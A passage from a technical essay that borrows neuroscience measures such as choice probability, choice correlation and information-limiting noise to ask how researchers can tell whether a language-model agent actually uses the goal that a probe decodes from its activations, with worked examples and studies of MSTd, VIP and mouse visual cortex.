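where σ_k is the standard deviation of unit k at a fixed goal.

Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, connect the two measures by assuming that the animal compares a continuous estimate with a threshold. If it makes both choices equally often and the correlation is weak, then

choice probability ≈ ½ + (√2/π) C_k ≈ 0.5 + 0.45 C_k

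The average choice probability of 0.55 in MT therefore corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11, which means that a typical neuron accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in the animal's estimate. If the animal makes one choice 90 per cent of the time, the same correlation moves choice probability about 1.2 times as far from 0.5 as it does when choices are evenly split. The formula holds whether the neuron influences the decision or the decision influences the neuron.

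A unit's choice correlation depends on its own weight and on the weights of every unit it is correlated with, because the weights enter through Σw. *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* (Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2013) derives this relationship for the standard model, in which a decision is a weighted sum of neural activity, and shows how to recover the weights from the choice correlations. Multiplying each C_k by σ_k gives a vector proportional to Σw. If the researcher knows Σ, multiplying that vector by Σ⁻¹ gives the read-out weights up to a constant factor. For an agent that is right on average, the condition wᵀf′ = 1 fixes that factor.

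Two units are enough to show both the problem and the solution. Suppose that this time both units rise by one for every column the goal moves, so f′ = (1, 1). Each has a noise variance of 1 and their noise correlates at 0.8. The system reads only the first, so w = (1, 0). Then

Σw = (1, 0.8) and wᵀΣw = 1

and the choice correlations are 1 and 0.8. In a two-choice task, a correlation of 0.8 would mean a choice probability of about 0.88, far above the average in MT. Yet changing unit 2 would have no effect on behaviour.

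The best linear probe gives both units a weight of 0.5, because they carry the same signal with the same amount of noise. Its estimate has a variance of 0.9, compared with 1 for the system's own. At a fixed goal its errors correlate with the system's at 0.95, although half of its weight is on a unit that the system ignores. Running the calculation backwards recovers the true weights:

Σ⁻¹(1, 0.8) = ((1 − 0.8 × 0.8)/0.36, (0.8 − 0.8 × 1)/0.36) = (1, 0)

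If the activity and the behaviour come from the same inputs, this is the same as a linear regression of behaviour on the activity of all units together, with the goal held fixed. The regression gives unit 2 a weight of zero because unit 1 already explains all the behaviour that unit 2 could.

The method requires recordings of all the units that matter. A researcher who recorded only unit 2 would attribute the whole effect to it. When units are near copies of each other, small measurement errors can also cause large errors in the recovered weights. Suppose the noise in the two units correlates at 0.99, and a researcher who measures choice correlations in separate sessions gets 0.98 for unit 2 instead of the correct 0.99. The recovered weights are then about (1.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 0). In an artificial network, the researcher can record every unit at a site on the same inputs, although units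 at other sites may still be missing from the regression.

A low choice probability is as hard to interpret as a high one. Many economic models assume that decisions depend on cells in the orbitofrontal cortex that signal the value of an offer, but these cells have low choice probabilities. *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (2015) explains that the low values could result from the cells' read-out weights or from the amount and structure of their shared noise.

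### Why activity can predict a choice without causing it

*Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex* (Macke and Nienborg, 2019) describes several ways a neuron's activity can correlate with a choice. The neuron may influence the choice, or the choice may influence the neuron through feedback. Earlier trials or some other factor may also affect both. Because the brain has many feedback loops, several of these can happen at once.

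In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) simulated shared variability in 1,000 model neurons. They divided the neurons into two pools and let a decoder use only the first. Neurons in the second pool still predicted the decoder's choices as long as their noise correlated with that of the first pool. Without correlations between the pools, the second pool predicted choices only if the decoder gave it some weight.

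Even when a neuron influences a choice, the correlation between its firing and the choice may have the wrong sign. Some neurons in the motion area MSTd fire less when a monkey chooses the direction they prefer visually. Gu and colleagues argued from their simulations that the brain treats these neurons' firing as evidence against that direction. But Macke and Nienborg describe a later experiment in which electrically stimulating sites with such signals pushed choices towards the visually preferred direction. If the stimulated neurons were of the same kind as those in the earlier work, a neuron can push choices towards a direction even though it fires less when the monkey chooses that direction.

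General changes in alertness or motivation are a less convincing explanation, at least when the animal has to tell one feature from another. Macke and Nienborg point out that such a change would raise the firing of both neurons that prefer upward motion and neurons that prefer downward motion. If it happened to coincide with "up" choices, it would produce positive choice correlations in the first group and negative ones in the second, which would cancel on average. A common cause can produce the pattern that experiments usually find only if it favours a particular direction. Britten and colleagues made a similar argument about attention. Choice probability was still above chance when none of the dots moved together, even though there was then no right answer for a more attentive monkey to find.

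Previous trials can bias the current choice. In Mohr and Kelly's (2026) *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity in decisions*, people compared two patterns and picked the lower one 58.7 per cent of the time after picking the upper one on the previous trial. If the previous choice also leaves a trace in sensory activity, that activity will predict the next choice without contributing to it. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Macke and Nienborg describe a study of visual area V2 in monkeys in which earlier trials helped to predict both a neuron's firing and the current choice. Removing the part that earlier trials could predict barely changed the correlation between firing and choice.

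Feedback affects the shared noise as well as individual neurons. Bondy and colleagues (2018) recorded from the primary visual cortex while monkeys did different discrimination tasks on the same kind of visual input. The pattern of noise correlations changed with the task instruction, so it cannot have come only from shared noise in the input. The correlations between neurons and choices also depended on feedback that the task engaged. This complicates recovering read-out weights, because Σ from one task may not hold in another. Σ may also change in a language model when its prompt asks for something different, so it is safer to estimate Σ with the instructions that the agent will follow.

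### What timing can settle

Neuroscientists have often tried to use timing to separate causes from consequences. In MT, the difference in firing between the two choices appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the neurons' response and then stayed constant. Britten and colleagues took this as evidence against feedback, which they expected to grow as the decision formed.

In many later studies, choice probability did grow during the trial. Mohr and Kelly cite one in which the early part of the stimulus influenced the choice most, but choice probability peaked late. If late neural activity had driven the choice, the late part of the stimulus should have mattered more than it did. Macke and Nienborg conclude from such comparisons that feedback is the main source of choice signals, at least later in a trial. When an animal commits to an answer before the trial ends, neural activity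 after that point can reflect the decision without affecting it.

Mohr and Kelly looked for a signal that predicts choices but occurs too early to be feedback from the decision. Eighteen people judged which of two arrays of striped patches had the higher contrast, and had to answer within 400 or 600 milliseconds. The task was so hard that they were right only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers measured C1, a brief electrical response that scalp electrodes pick up 70 to 90 milliseconds after a stimulus appears and that mostly reflects the first activity to reach the primary visual cortex. After accounting for the stimulus, C1 predicted people's choices when they responded after roughly 230 to 400 milliseconds. This is consistent with a brief signal that comes too late to affect the fastest responses and is outweighed by later evidence in the slowest.

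They also controlled for the previous choice and for 13 other brain signals that predicted the answer, some of which appeared before the stimulus. If attention to one side had explained the link, these controls should have weakened it, but the coefficient for C1 rose from 0.04 to 0.058. This is good evidence that the decision draws on early visual activity, although scalp electrodes would miss any common cause that produces no measurable signal at the scalp.

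In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) measured a choice signal in local field potentials (slow electrical signals from groups of cells and their inputs) in the visual areas MT and V4. They then injected a drug that stopped nearby neurons from firing. Since neurons affect other areas by firing, any choice signal that remained could not be influencing the decision from that site.

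| Frequency band of the field potential | Choice probability before the drug | Choice probability after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The high-gamma signal disappeared but the low-gamma signal remained, so the low-gamma signal must have come from elsewhere in the brain. Both occurred 50 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, so timing alone would not have separated them. A third signal, between 5 and 30 Hz, partly reflected the outcomes of earlier trials. The effects are small and come from 14 sessions, but the difference between the two gamma bands appeared in both brain areas.

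The researchers also trained a linear decoder to identify the stimulus from the high-gamma signal. In V4, its accuracy was 62.6 per cent before the drug and 61.6 per cent after it, so decoding accuracy alone gave almost no sign that the site had stopped sending signals to the rest of the brain. In MT, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 51.9 per cent. This drop was not statistically significant, but it left accuracy only slightly above chance.

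### Which causes remain in an artificial agent

The architecture of an artificial network can rule out some of these explanations. In a standard language model, activity moves from lower layers to higher ones within a forward pass, and only from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Activity at the end of the prompt therefore cannot depend on the action the model writes afterwards, so feedback from that action cannot explain a correlation between the two.

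Earlier actions can still affect the decoded goal. If the prompt lists the agent's previous moves, an agent that has been going right may keep going right, and a probe may use the same list to predict that the goal is on the right. Starting every test on a fresh grid removes this problem. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, the state may contain a plan from several steps ago. The decoded goal could then result from a decision the agent has already made.

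Written reasoning creates a problem similar to the one caused by feedback at the end of a monkey's trial. Once a model has written that it will go right, the activity at later positions can contain that decision, and a probe may use it to predict a likely goal. Recording before the reasoning begins avoids this. Even within one forward pass, a lower layer may already have determined the next action before activity reaches the probed layer. The control from the previous section, shuffling goal labels among inputs with the same next action, helps detect this.

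Shared variability and common input are harder to remove in an artificial network than in the brain. Britten and colleagues could show the same dots repeatedly and still see neurons' responses vary. An artificial network usually has no such internal noise. If a model samples its words at random, its action may differ between two runs on the same prompt, but the activity at the end of the prompt is the same in both runs, so it cannot predict the difference. At that site, any correlation between errors in the decoded goal and errors in behaviour must come from differences between inputs.

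Yang and colleagues' work on nuisance variation suggests that such correlations can still be informative. In their experiment, monkeys judged whether the tilt of a striped pattern came from a narrow or a wide range of tilts. The tilt was a nuisance variable because the same tilt could come from either range. Squares and products of neural responses in the primary visual cortex carried information about the right answer, and the ones that carried more also tended to predict the monkey's choice better.

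To find the source of this relationship, the researchers combined responses from different trials. The relationship stayed the same when the trials had nearly the same tilt, which scrambled only the neurons' internal noise, but it almost vanished when the tilts differed. For squared responses, the correlation between the predicted and the measured link to choice then fell from 0.65 to 0.05 in one monkey and from 0.83 to 0.10 in the other. Variation in the input was enough to produce the relationship between activity and choice.

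The theory assumes feedforward processing, which describes a single pass through a network better than it describes the cortex. It also needs a task that has a modest number of nuisance variables and is hard enough that the subject makes mistakes. Applying the theory to goal-seeking agents is an inference. We also can't determine from the shuffles in the monkey study which neurons the brain used. The tilt affected many neurons at once, so a neuron that the brain did not use could also have predicted the choice.

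### Regressing actions on the decoded and the true goal

A version of the test for agents starts with many grids for each goal location, with different walls, starting positions and prompt wordings. The grids have to be hard enough for the agent to end up in the wrong place fairly often. After training the probe on separate grids, the researcher records the decoded goal column, d, before the agent reasons or moves. The column where the agent finally stops serves as its behavioural estimate, ĝ. The regression is

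ĝ = c + βg + γd + (terms for walls, starting position and wording) + error

where g is the true goal column and c is a constant. The coefficient γ measures how many columns the agent's destination shifts when the decoded goal shifts by one and the true goal stays put. The coefficient β measures the reverse. Including g makes it possible to pool the data from all the goal locations while still comparing inputs with the same goal.

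Under the linear model from the first section, with the best linear probe for the site, the coefficients should come out as follows.

| What the agent reads | β (true goal) | γ (decoded goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the probed site | 0 | 1 |
| Only another site, with unrelated errors | 1 | 0 |
| Both equally, with unrelated errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only another site that is an exact copy | 0 | 1 |

It may seem surprising that γ is 1 in the first row even if the agent's read-out weights are nothing like the probe's. At a fixed goal,

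γ = pᵀΣw / (pᵀΣp)

where p holds the probe's weights. The best probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, so Σp points along the signal direction f′ and equals f′ times the probe's error variance, v. The numerator is then v × f′ᵀw, which is just v for any agent that is right on average. The denominator is also v. In the two-unit example, both are 0.9. A slope of 1 therefore leaves the agent's weights completely open.

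This result assumes that the decoded goal moves by one column, on average, when the true goal does. Probes that minimise squared error pull their predictions towards the average goal, and ridge regression pulls them further, so the researcher should rescale d before fitting the regression. A probe that is far from the best for its site can give a slope well away from 1 even if the agent uses the site.

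If the agent reads only this site, the correlation between the best probe's errors and the agent's equals the standard deviation of the probe's errors divided by that of the agent's. For example, if the probe is typically off by half a column and the agent by two, the correlation is only 0.25 even though the agent reads nothing else, because most of the agent's errors come from how it reads the activity or from what happens afterwards. Very accurate probes are hard to test this way because they make few errors to compare.

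Sample size matters for the same reason. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 125 inputs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. It needs about 650 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11, the typical value for a neuron in MT.

Many agents produce only one step at a time, and one step isn't enough to identify the destination. For these agents, the researcher can use the grids on which the best first step toward the true goal differs from the best first step toward the decoded goal. If the agent takes a wrong step, and the three wrong moves are equally likely, the step will match the decoded goal a third of the time by chance. These grids may be scarce, because when the probe misses by a single square, the best first step is usually the same for both squares unless the agent is close to the goal or in line with it.

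Errors should also be compared by direction. A crowded grid may cause errors in both the probe and the agent for unrelated reasons, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. Counting failures alone would then make the two seem linked. But if the causes are unrelated, there is no particular reason for the agent to miss on the same side as the probe. Macke and Nienborg apply the same reasoning to changes in alertness.

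Some features of the input push the decoded goal and the agent's actions in the same direction. A long wall to the left of the goal might shift the decoded goal to the right, and might also force the agent to detour to the right, even if the agent represents the goal's location exactly. The regression's wall terms can remove this effect only if they describe the walls well enough. A stricter check adapts Yang and colleagues' shuffles by swapping decoded goals between inputs with the same true goal, starting position and walls but different wording. If the swapped values predict the agent's actions as well as the real ones, the shared layout explains the link between the decoded goal and the actions. If the real values predict better, the wording must be affecting both.

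The same regression can be used with nonlinear probes. Yang and colleagues extend choice correlation from single neurons to any function of their activity, such as the product of two responses, and a nonlinear probe's output is such a function. In their earlier example of two units that matter only when compared, neither unit alone would correlate with behaviour, but their product would. The slope is no longer predicted to be exactly 1, because that prediction comes from the linear model.

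If the probe makes enough errors and the estimate is precise, a slope near zero suggests that the agent does not use the goal in the form that the probe decodes. A slope near 1 is consistent with both the first and last rows of the table. Adding more grids would not help distinguish them, because an exact copy makes the same errors on every grid.

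## Redundant goal information and what it hides

Copies of a goal signal are likely to share an error that arises before the signal spreads to many units. Similarly, neurons in the cortex receive their signals from a smaller number of input neurons, so they share any noise in those signals.

### Noise that looks like a change of goal

Suppose that a network misjudges the goal's column before the signal reaches the probed site. The misjudgement, δ, differs from input to input and has variance ε. Every unit at the site then responds as though the goal were at g + δ, so the activity of unit k shifts by f′_kδ, where f′_k is that unit's entry in the signal direction f′. If Σ₀ is the covariance of all the other noise, the total noise covariance is

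Σ = Σ₀ + εf′f′ᵀ

The added term describes information-limiting correlations, also known as differential correlations. No read-out can average them away. An agent that is right on average has wᵀf′ = 1, so δ passes into its estimate in full, and the variance of the estimate is

wᵀΣw = wᵀΣ₀w + ε

More units or better weights can shrink the first term, but the second stays the same.

Neuroscientists usually express this limit in terms of information, I, which here means one divided by the variance of the best linear estimate that is right on average. If I₀ is the information the site would hold without the shared error, then 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, which rearranges to

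I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

However large I₀ becomes, I stays below 1/ε.

In an invented example, each unit's activity at a site shifts by 0.1 when the goal moves one column, and each unit has noise of variance 1 that is independent across units, apart from the shared error. Each unit adds 0.1² = 0.01 to I₀, so I₀ = 0.01N. With ε = 0.1, the site's information is 0.91 for 100 units, 5 for 1,000 units and 9.1 for 10,000, and it never reaches 10. The typical error of the best estimate falls from 1.05 columns to 0.45 and then to 0.33, but it cannot fall below about 0.32.

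The noise correlations behind this ceiling are tiny, about 0.001 between any two units in the example. Detecting that in a single pair would take nearly 8 million inputs at the significance level and power used in the previous section. Yet at 1,000 units, these correlations halve the information. Large correlations, however, can be harmless. *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes* (Le and Wei, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated neurons. When the whole population's responses grew and shrank together from trial to trial, the neurons became strongly correlated, but this did not limit how precisely the population could encode the stimulus.

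### The pattern expected of optimal decoding

Shared error also affects choice correlations, the correlations between each unit's activity and behaviour at a fixed goal. These depend on Σw, which is now

Σw = Σ₀w + εf′

If the read-out averages enough units, the first part becomes negligible and the variance of the behavioural estimate approaches ε. The choice correlation of unit k is then

C_k ≈ √ε f′_k / σ_k

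The formula no longer contains the read-out weights, so a unit's choice correlation depends on how well the unit encodes the goal, not on whether the agent reads that unit.

The best possible read-out produces the same pattern. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, so Σw is proportional to f′, and the choice correlations are exactly

C_k = ϑ / ϑ_k

where ϑ is the standard deviation of the behavioural estimate and ϑ_k = σ_k/f′_k is the standard deviation of an estimate based on unit k alone. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues use this formula as a practical test of optimal decoding, since it requires no knowledge of how the neurons' noise is correlated. But when ϑ is close to √ε, the two formulas are the same, and many other read-outs pass the test too.

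Suppose that an agent reads half of the units in the example, with equal weights, and ignores the other half.

| Units at the site | Choice correlation of a unit the agent reads | Choice correlation of a unit it ignores | Optimal prediction, ϑ/ϑ_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.145 | 0.007 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

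A researcher can easily tell which units the agent reads when there are 100, but with 10,000, distinguishing one unit in each half from the other would take roughly half a million inputs. Pooling units would help only if the researcher already had a candidate group in mind.

Feedback from the brain's decision can also produce the pattern. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues explain that a neuron driven purely by the animal's decision would appear to encode the stimulus exactly as precisely as the animal does. Other noise in the neuron weakens its apparent tuning and its link to the choice by the same amount, so its choice correlation still matches the optimal prediction. This explanation does not apply within a single forward pass of a language model.

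A mismatch with the pattern is more informative. If the agent reads the site but most of its errors arise later, every choice correlation falls below ϑ/ϑ_k by the same factor. Choice signals can also lie in an unrelated direction. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* reports that activity in the motion area MT predicted monkeys' choices well, but that a neuron's weight in this prediction was almost unrelated to its sensitivity to motion (the correlation was 0.04). Shared error along f′ would have made the two correlated.

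Information-limiting correlations may also explain why single neurons predict behaviour at all. In the example with 100,000 units and no shared error, an optimal read-out would give each unit a choice correlation of only 0.003, far below the typical 0.11 in MT. *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (Pitkow, 2015) proposes two possible explanations for the larger choice correlations. The neurons may share information-limiting noise and be decoded almost optimally, or the brain may decode them poorly because it ignores the correlations between them. Choice correlations in the motion area MSTd and in two groups of nuclei that process balance and movement fit near-optimal decoding with shared noise.

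### Whether information in the visual cortex levels off

*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence for a ceiling on information in mice watching stripes drift in eight directions. The researchers recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. Information about the direction grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise, the information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

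If each neuron adds a fixed amount c to I₀, the formula for information becomes

1/I = (1/c)(1/N) + ε

Plotting 1/I against 1/N should therefore give a straight line that meets the vertical axis at ε. The measurements fell almost exactly on such lines, all of which met the axis above zero. By extrapolation, tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in the area, would hold 95 per cent of the information. In the invented example, 19,000 units would hold that share.

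Kafashan and colleagues also looked for a small group of neurons that held most of the information. About 30 per cent of the neurons recovered 90 per cent of the information for telling one pair of directions apart, but the same neurons recovered only about 55 per cent for a neighbouring pair. When the researchers chose neurons for their usefulness across all directions, they needed about as many as when they added neurons at random. The same could happen with goals, so if a few units are enough to decode goals well in one corner of a grid, they should also be tested on goals elsewhere.

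In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons in mice. From activity in the primary visual cortex, they could distinguish orientations only 0.35 degrees apart, and from higher visual areas, 0.37 degrees. In behavioural experiments, mice need differences almost 100 times larger. When mice performed a discrimination task, variability in the primary visual cortex did not explain the variability in their behaviour. The researchers conclude that the animals' perception is limited by how later stages decode the signals.

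The mice may still have used the primary visual cortex. Even if a mouse relied on nothing else, its errors would correlate with the best decoder's at only around 0.01, because the mouse's errors are so much larger. Detecting such a correlation would take nearly 80,000 trials.

Marius Pachitariu, one of Stringer's co-authors, suggested to Janelia, their research campus, that other studies may have found less precise signals because they recorded fewer neurons. Le and Wei's analysis supports this. When they cut Stringer and colleagues' data down to the numbers of neurons in earlier studies, standard decoding put the limiting noise at about 4 degrees, close to the 5 degrees or more that those studies had implied.

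*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) presents a newer theory that disputes the ceiling itself. It reanalyses Stringer and colleagues' recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, splitting the noise into its principal components, the independent patterns in which activity varies. The information each pattern adds depends on how much of the signal lies along it, divided by its noise variance. The noisiest patterns can impose a ceiling because their variance grows in proportion to the number of neurons, as the strength of the signal does, but only if the signal is concentrated in them strongly enough. Otherwise, the many quieter patterns keep adding information.

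Moosavi and colleagues measured that concentration with an exponent for how steeply the share of the signal rises with a pattern's noise variance. In one mouse, the exponent was 1.42, and information would have a ceiling only if it were above 1.86. The exponent was also too low for a ceiling in the other four mice, and correcting for the limited number of trials didn't change the result for any of the five. For the first mouse, the theory predicts that information grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52. The typical error would keep shrinking as neurons were added, but halving it would take about 15 times as many neurons, compared with four times as many if their noise were independent.

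Moosavi and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions from a good fit. Because nobody knows how I₀ grows, the formula I₀/(1 + εI₀) can fit almost any curve measured over a limited range. Kafashan and colleagues did test alternatives to steady growth and found that steady growth fitted best, but they used only a few hundred neurons. In support of the earlier work, Moosavi and colleagues prove that if information in ever larger samples from a fixed population rises towards a ceiling, the noise covariance must contain a term of the form εf′f′ᵀ.

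Le and Wei analyze the same recordings and reach a different conclusion. They divide the neurons into two halves, train a decoder on each half and compare the decoders' errors. The errors are δ + φ₁ and δ + φ₂, where δ is shared and φ₁ and φ₂ come from noise private to each half. If the private parts are independent of each other and of δ, the covariance of the two errors is the variance of δ, which is ε. This method gives limiting noise with a standard deviation of about 0.26 degrees for the recordings that Moosavi and colleagues used, and 0.82 degrees for another set from the same laboratory, with orientations from the whole circle.

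The estimate of 0.26 degrees was still falling slightly as Le and Wei went beyond 5,000 neurons. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring such small noise, but the estimate would also keep falling if information grew without limit. The journal eLife assessed the evidence for the method's robustness as incomplete. It is unclear from these data whether the error would eventually stop shrinking. Kafashan and colleagues note that information must level off because the senses are noisy, and Moosavi and colleagues accept that the retina imposes a limit, which their theory leaves out. Both analyses find redundancy in real populations of neurons, and that alone makes it hard to tell which neurons an animal reads.

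### Two brain areas and one sense of direction

The first section described the most thoroughly analysed case of a decodable signal that may go unused. VIP neurons predicted monkeys' judgements of heading better than MSTd neurons did, but only inactivating MSTd made the judgements worse. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analysed experiments in which a monkey sat on a platform facing a screen. Either the platform moved or a pattern on the screen simulated movement, and the monkey looked at one of two targets to report whether it was heading left or right of straight ahead. The recordings covered 129 neurons in MSTd and 88 in VIP.

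Individual neurons in MSTd and VIP were about equally precise, so precision does not explain why VIP neurons predicted choices better. In MSTd, choice correlations were 1.11 times the optimal prediction ϑ/ϑ_k when the platform moved and 1.24 times when the movement was visual. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. In VIP, the ratios were 2.37 and 1.98.

The inactivation experiments used muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. Because the VIP recordings and injections came from different monkeys, the researchers repeated the test in another animal, targeting VIP sites where they had found high choice correlations, and got a similar result.

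To explain the mismatch, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues treat the areas like the two parallel sites in the first section, with shares a_M for MSTd and a_V for VIP. If the two areas' own estimates of heading have error variances ε_M and ε_V and covariance ε_MV, the variance of the behavioural estimate is

a_M²ε_M + a_V²ε_V + 2a_M a_V ε_MV

Silencing VIP makes the estimate depend only on MSTd, so the estimate's variance becomes ε_M. This assumes that the animal stays unbiased, as the monkeys did, and that MSTd's activity does not change.

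The researchers could not record from both areas at once, so they did not know ε_MV. They found two explanations that fit the data, depending on the structure of the noise. The table gives their central estimates for trials with platform movement. The typical errors follow from the formula, with VIP's very small share in the second scheme rounded to zero.

| | VIP gets too much weight | VIP gets almost none |
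|---|---|---|
| Error variance in MSTd, ε_M | 15 | 5 |
| Error variance in VIP, ε_V | 45 | 38 |
| Covariance, ε_MV | 0 | 10 |
| Share of VIP, a_V | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Typical error with both areas | 4.1° | 2.2° |
| Typical error with VIP silenced | 3.9° | 2.2° |
| Typical error with MSTd silenced | 6.7° | 6.2° |

In the scheme on the left, the brain relies on VIP for more than half of its estimate, although VIP is the noisier area and its best share would be 0.25. Silencing VIP moves its share from well above this value to well below it, and both shares happen to impair performance by about the same amount. Silencing an area can therefore leave performance unchanged even when that area contributes a lot to behaviour.

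In the scheme on the right, VIP hardly contributes to the monkey's choices but predicts them because it shares noise with MSTd. With a covariance of 10 and an MSTd variance of 5, VIP's estimate is off by two degrees on average when MSTd's is off by one. If the monkey reads only MSTd, VIP's choice correlations should be twice the optimal prediction and MSTd's should equal it, which is close to the measured values. So an area that behaviour does not depend on can be more strongly correlated with choices than the area it does depend on.

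Given these figures, the best read-out would give VIP a small negative weight to cancel shared noise, as in the first section's two-unit example. This would reduce the typical error from 2.2 to 2.0 degrees. A probe trained on both areas would learn to use this negative weight, even though the monkey apparently does not.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues think the second scheme is much more likely. The first assumes that information keeps growing with the number of neurons, and it can explain the large choice correlations only if the brain reads little besides the noisiest patterns of activity. With 1,000 neurons, the brain would use less than 1 per cent of the available information under the first scheme and about 80 per cent under the second. They argue that an animal with so much unused information should keep improving with practice, whereas performance usually levels off within a few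 weeks. Stringer and colleagues' results weaken this argument somewhat, since mice seem to leave most of the information in their visual cortex unused. But that study tested mice judging orientation, and the monkeys had extensive training.

Stimulation experiments also favour the second scheme. *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, a review of research on these areas, reports that electrical stimulation of MSTd affected monkeys' heading judgements but stimulation of VIP did not. If VIP supplied 56 per cent of the estimate, shifting its signal should have shifted the monkeys' choices. But the stimulation may not have moved VIP's activity along its signal direction, so the lack of effect is not conclusive.

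Another explanation is that VIP reflects the decision instead of contributing to it. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, separated the effects of stimulus and choice on each neuron. Tuning in MSTd came mainly from sensory input, while choice signals dominated in VIP, and a VIP neuron's choice signal could not be predicted from its response to the stimulus. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues reply that simple feedback from the decision would bring choice correlations closer to the optimal prediction, whereas VIP's are about twice that prediction. More complicated feedback remains possible, as does a contribution from a third area, since silencing MSTd harmed performance less than either scheme predicts.

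Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues propose two experiments to distinguish their schemes. One would silence VIP gradually, with different doses of muscimol. If the brain gives VIP too much weight, performance should first improve and then return to about where it started. By the figures in the table, the typical error would fall from 4.1 to about 3.4 degrees when VIP has lost nearly three quarters of its influence. If the brain barely reads VIP, performance should not change at any dose.

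The other experiment is to measure choice correlations in MSTd while VIP is silent. These should rise to about 2.2 times their previous level if VIP had been supplying much of the estimate, because MSTd would now supply all of it, and stay about the same if VIP had been contributing almost nothing. Silencing MSTd and recording from VIP would not distinguish the two schemes, because both predict a similar change in VIP. Neither experiment requires measuring the noise correlations between the areas.

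### Measuring redundancy with goal probes

A simple check is to fit goal probes to random samples of N units at a site, for example 100, 300 and 1,000, and plot the variance of the probes' errors at a fixed goal against 1/N. The dispute over infinite populations matters little here, because a layer has a fixed number of units and a researcher can record all of them. The important feature of the curve is how early it flattens as N grows. If a probe on a random tenth of the units decodes the goal almost as well as a probe on the whole layer, very different read-outs could produce nearly the same behaviour.

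The probe can also cause a flat curve. Larger samples of units need more training data, and a probe without enough data may stop improving even though the larger samples contain more information about the goal. Le and Wei's split gives a second measure. The researcher trains separate probes on two random halves of the layer and calculates the covariance of their errors on held-out inputs with the same goal. If the errors are mostly unrelated, more units or more data should make the decoded goal more accurate. If the errors mostly agree, either the units share an error or both probes fail in the same way, for example because they are linear and the goal is encoded nonlinearly. Repeating the test with a small nonlinear probe would help distinguish these cases.

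The two probes can also come from different sites. Brain areas do not necessarily share all of their noise. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, recorded from the visual areas V1 and V4 at once while monkeys judged depth. Within each area, rapid fluctuations were more strongly correlated between neurons with similar tuning, and this kind of noise can limit information. Between the areas, correlations were weaker for neurons with similar tuning. Combining the areas could therefore remove some of the noise that limits each one.

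Transformers can copy goal information in several ways. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes to the next layer, so a goal signal may persist for many layers after the network computes it. These copies tend to have the same errors. Attention can also bring the goal from the prompt to several positions separately, and those copies share only the errors already in their source. A researcher who finds the goal at ten sites may therefore have found ten separate estimates or the same estimate ten times. The covariance of the probes' errors helps distinguish the two cases.

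How much error the copies share depends partly on the input. Suppose a prompt describes the goal vaguely, and the network's interpretation of it has an error with a variance of 1. Sites A and B both inherit this error, and each adds an independent error with a variance of 0.25. The agent reads only A. Regressing the agent's destination on the goal decoded from each site, with the true goal held fixed, gives a slope of 1 for A and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for B. Site B looks almost as important as A, although the agent ignores B. If the prompt gives the goal's exact position and the network interprets it correctly, the shared error disappears and the slope for B falls to 0, while the slope for A stays at 1.

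In the grid task of Arghal and colleagues, the goal is fully visible in the prompt, so there is no input noise of this kind, and any error in the decoded goal must come from the network's processing or from the probe. Later layers can also attend to the prompt directly, so an error at the probed position need not affect them. This setup makes it easier to tell copies of the goal apart but leaves fewer errors to compare.

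A vague prompt would produce more errors, but every site would share them. A better approach is to keep the goal's position exact and make it harder for the network to find, for instance with larger grids or decoy squares that resemble the goal. Errors that arise inside the network are more likely to differ between sites. They may still start in an early layer and spread, so the researcher should measure how much the sites' errors overlap before using them to decide which site the agent reads.

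## Comparing candidate read-outs with behaviour

A read-out model is a precise hypothesis about how the later stages of a network or brain turn the activity at a site into behaviour. A researcher calculates what several of these models predict from the same recordings and checks which prediction comes closest to the real behaviour, including its errors. The model that best matches behaviour may be quite bad at decoding the goal.

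In the two-unit example from the first section, unit 1 rises by one for every column the goal moves, unit 2 does not respond to the goal, and the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.8. The table lists the errors, in columns, that three read-outs would make on two inputs, next to the errors of a hypothetical agent. All three read-outs are correct on average.

| Noise in units 1 and 2 | Best probe, w = (1, −0.8) | Unit 1 alone, w = (1, 0) | Both units equally, w = (1, 1) | Agent |
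|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| +0.5, −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |

The best probe has the smallest error variance (0.36, against 1 and 3.6), but unit 1 alone comes closest to what this agent does.

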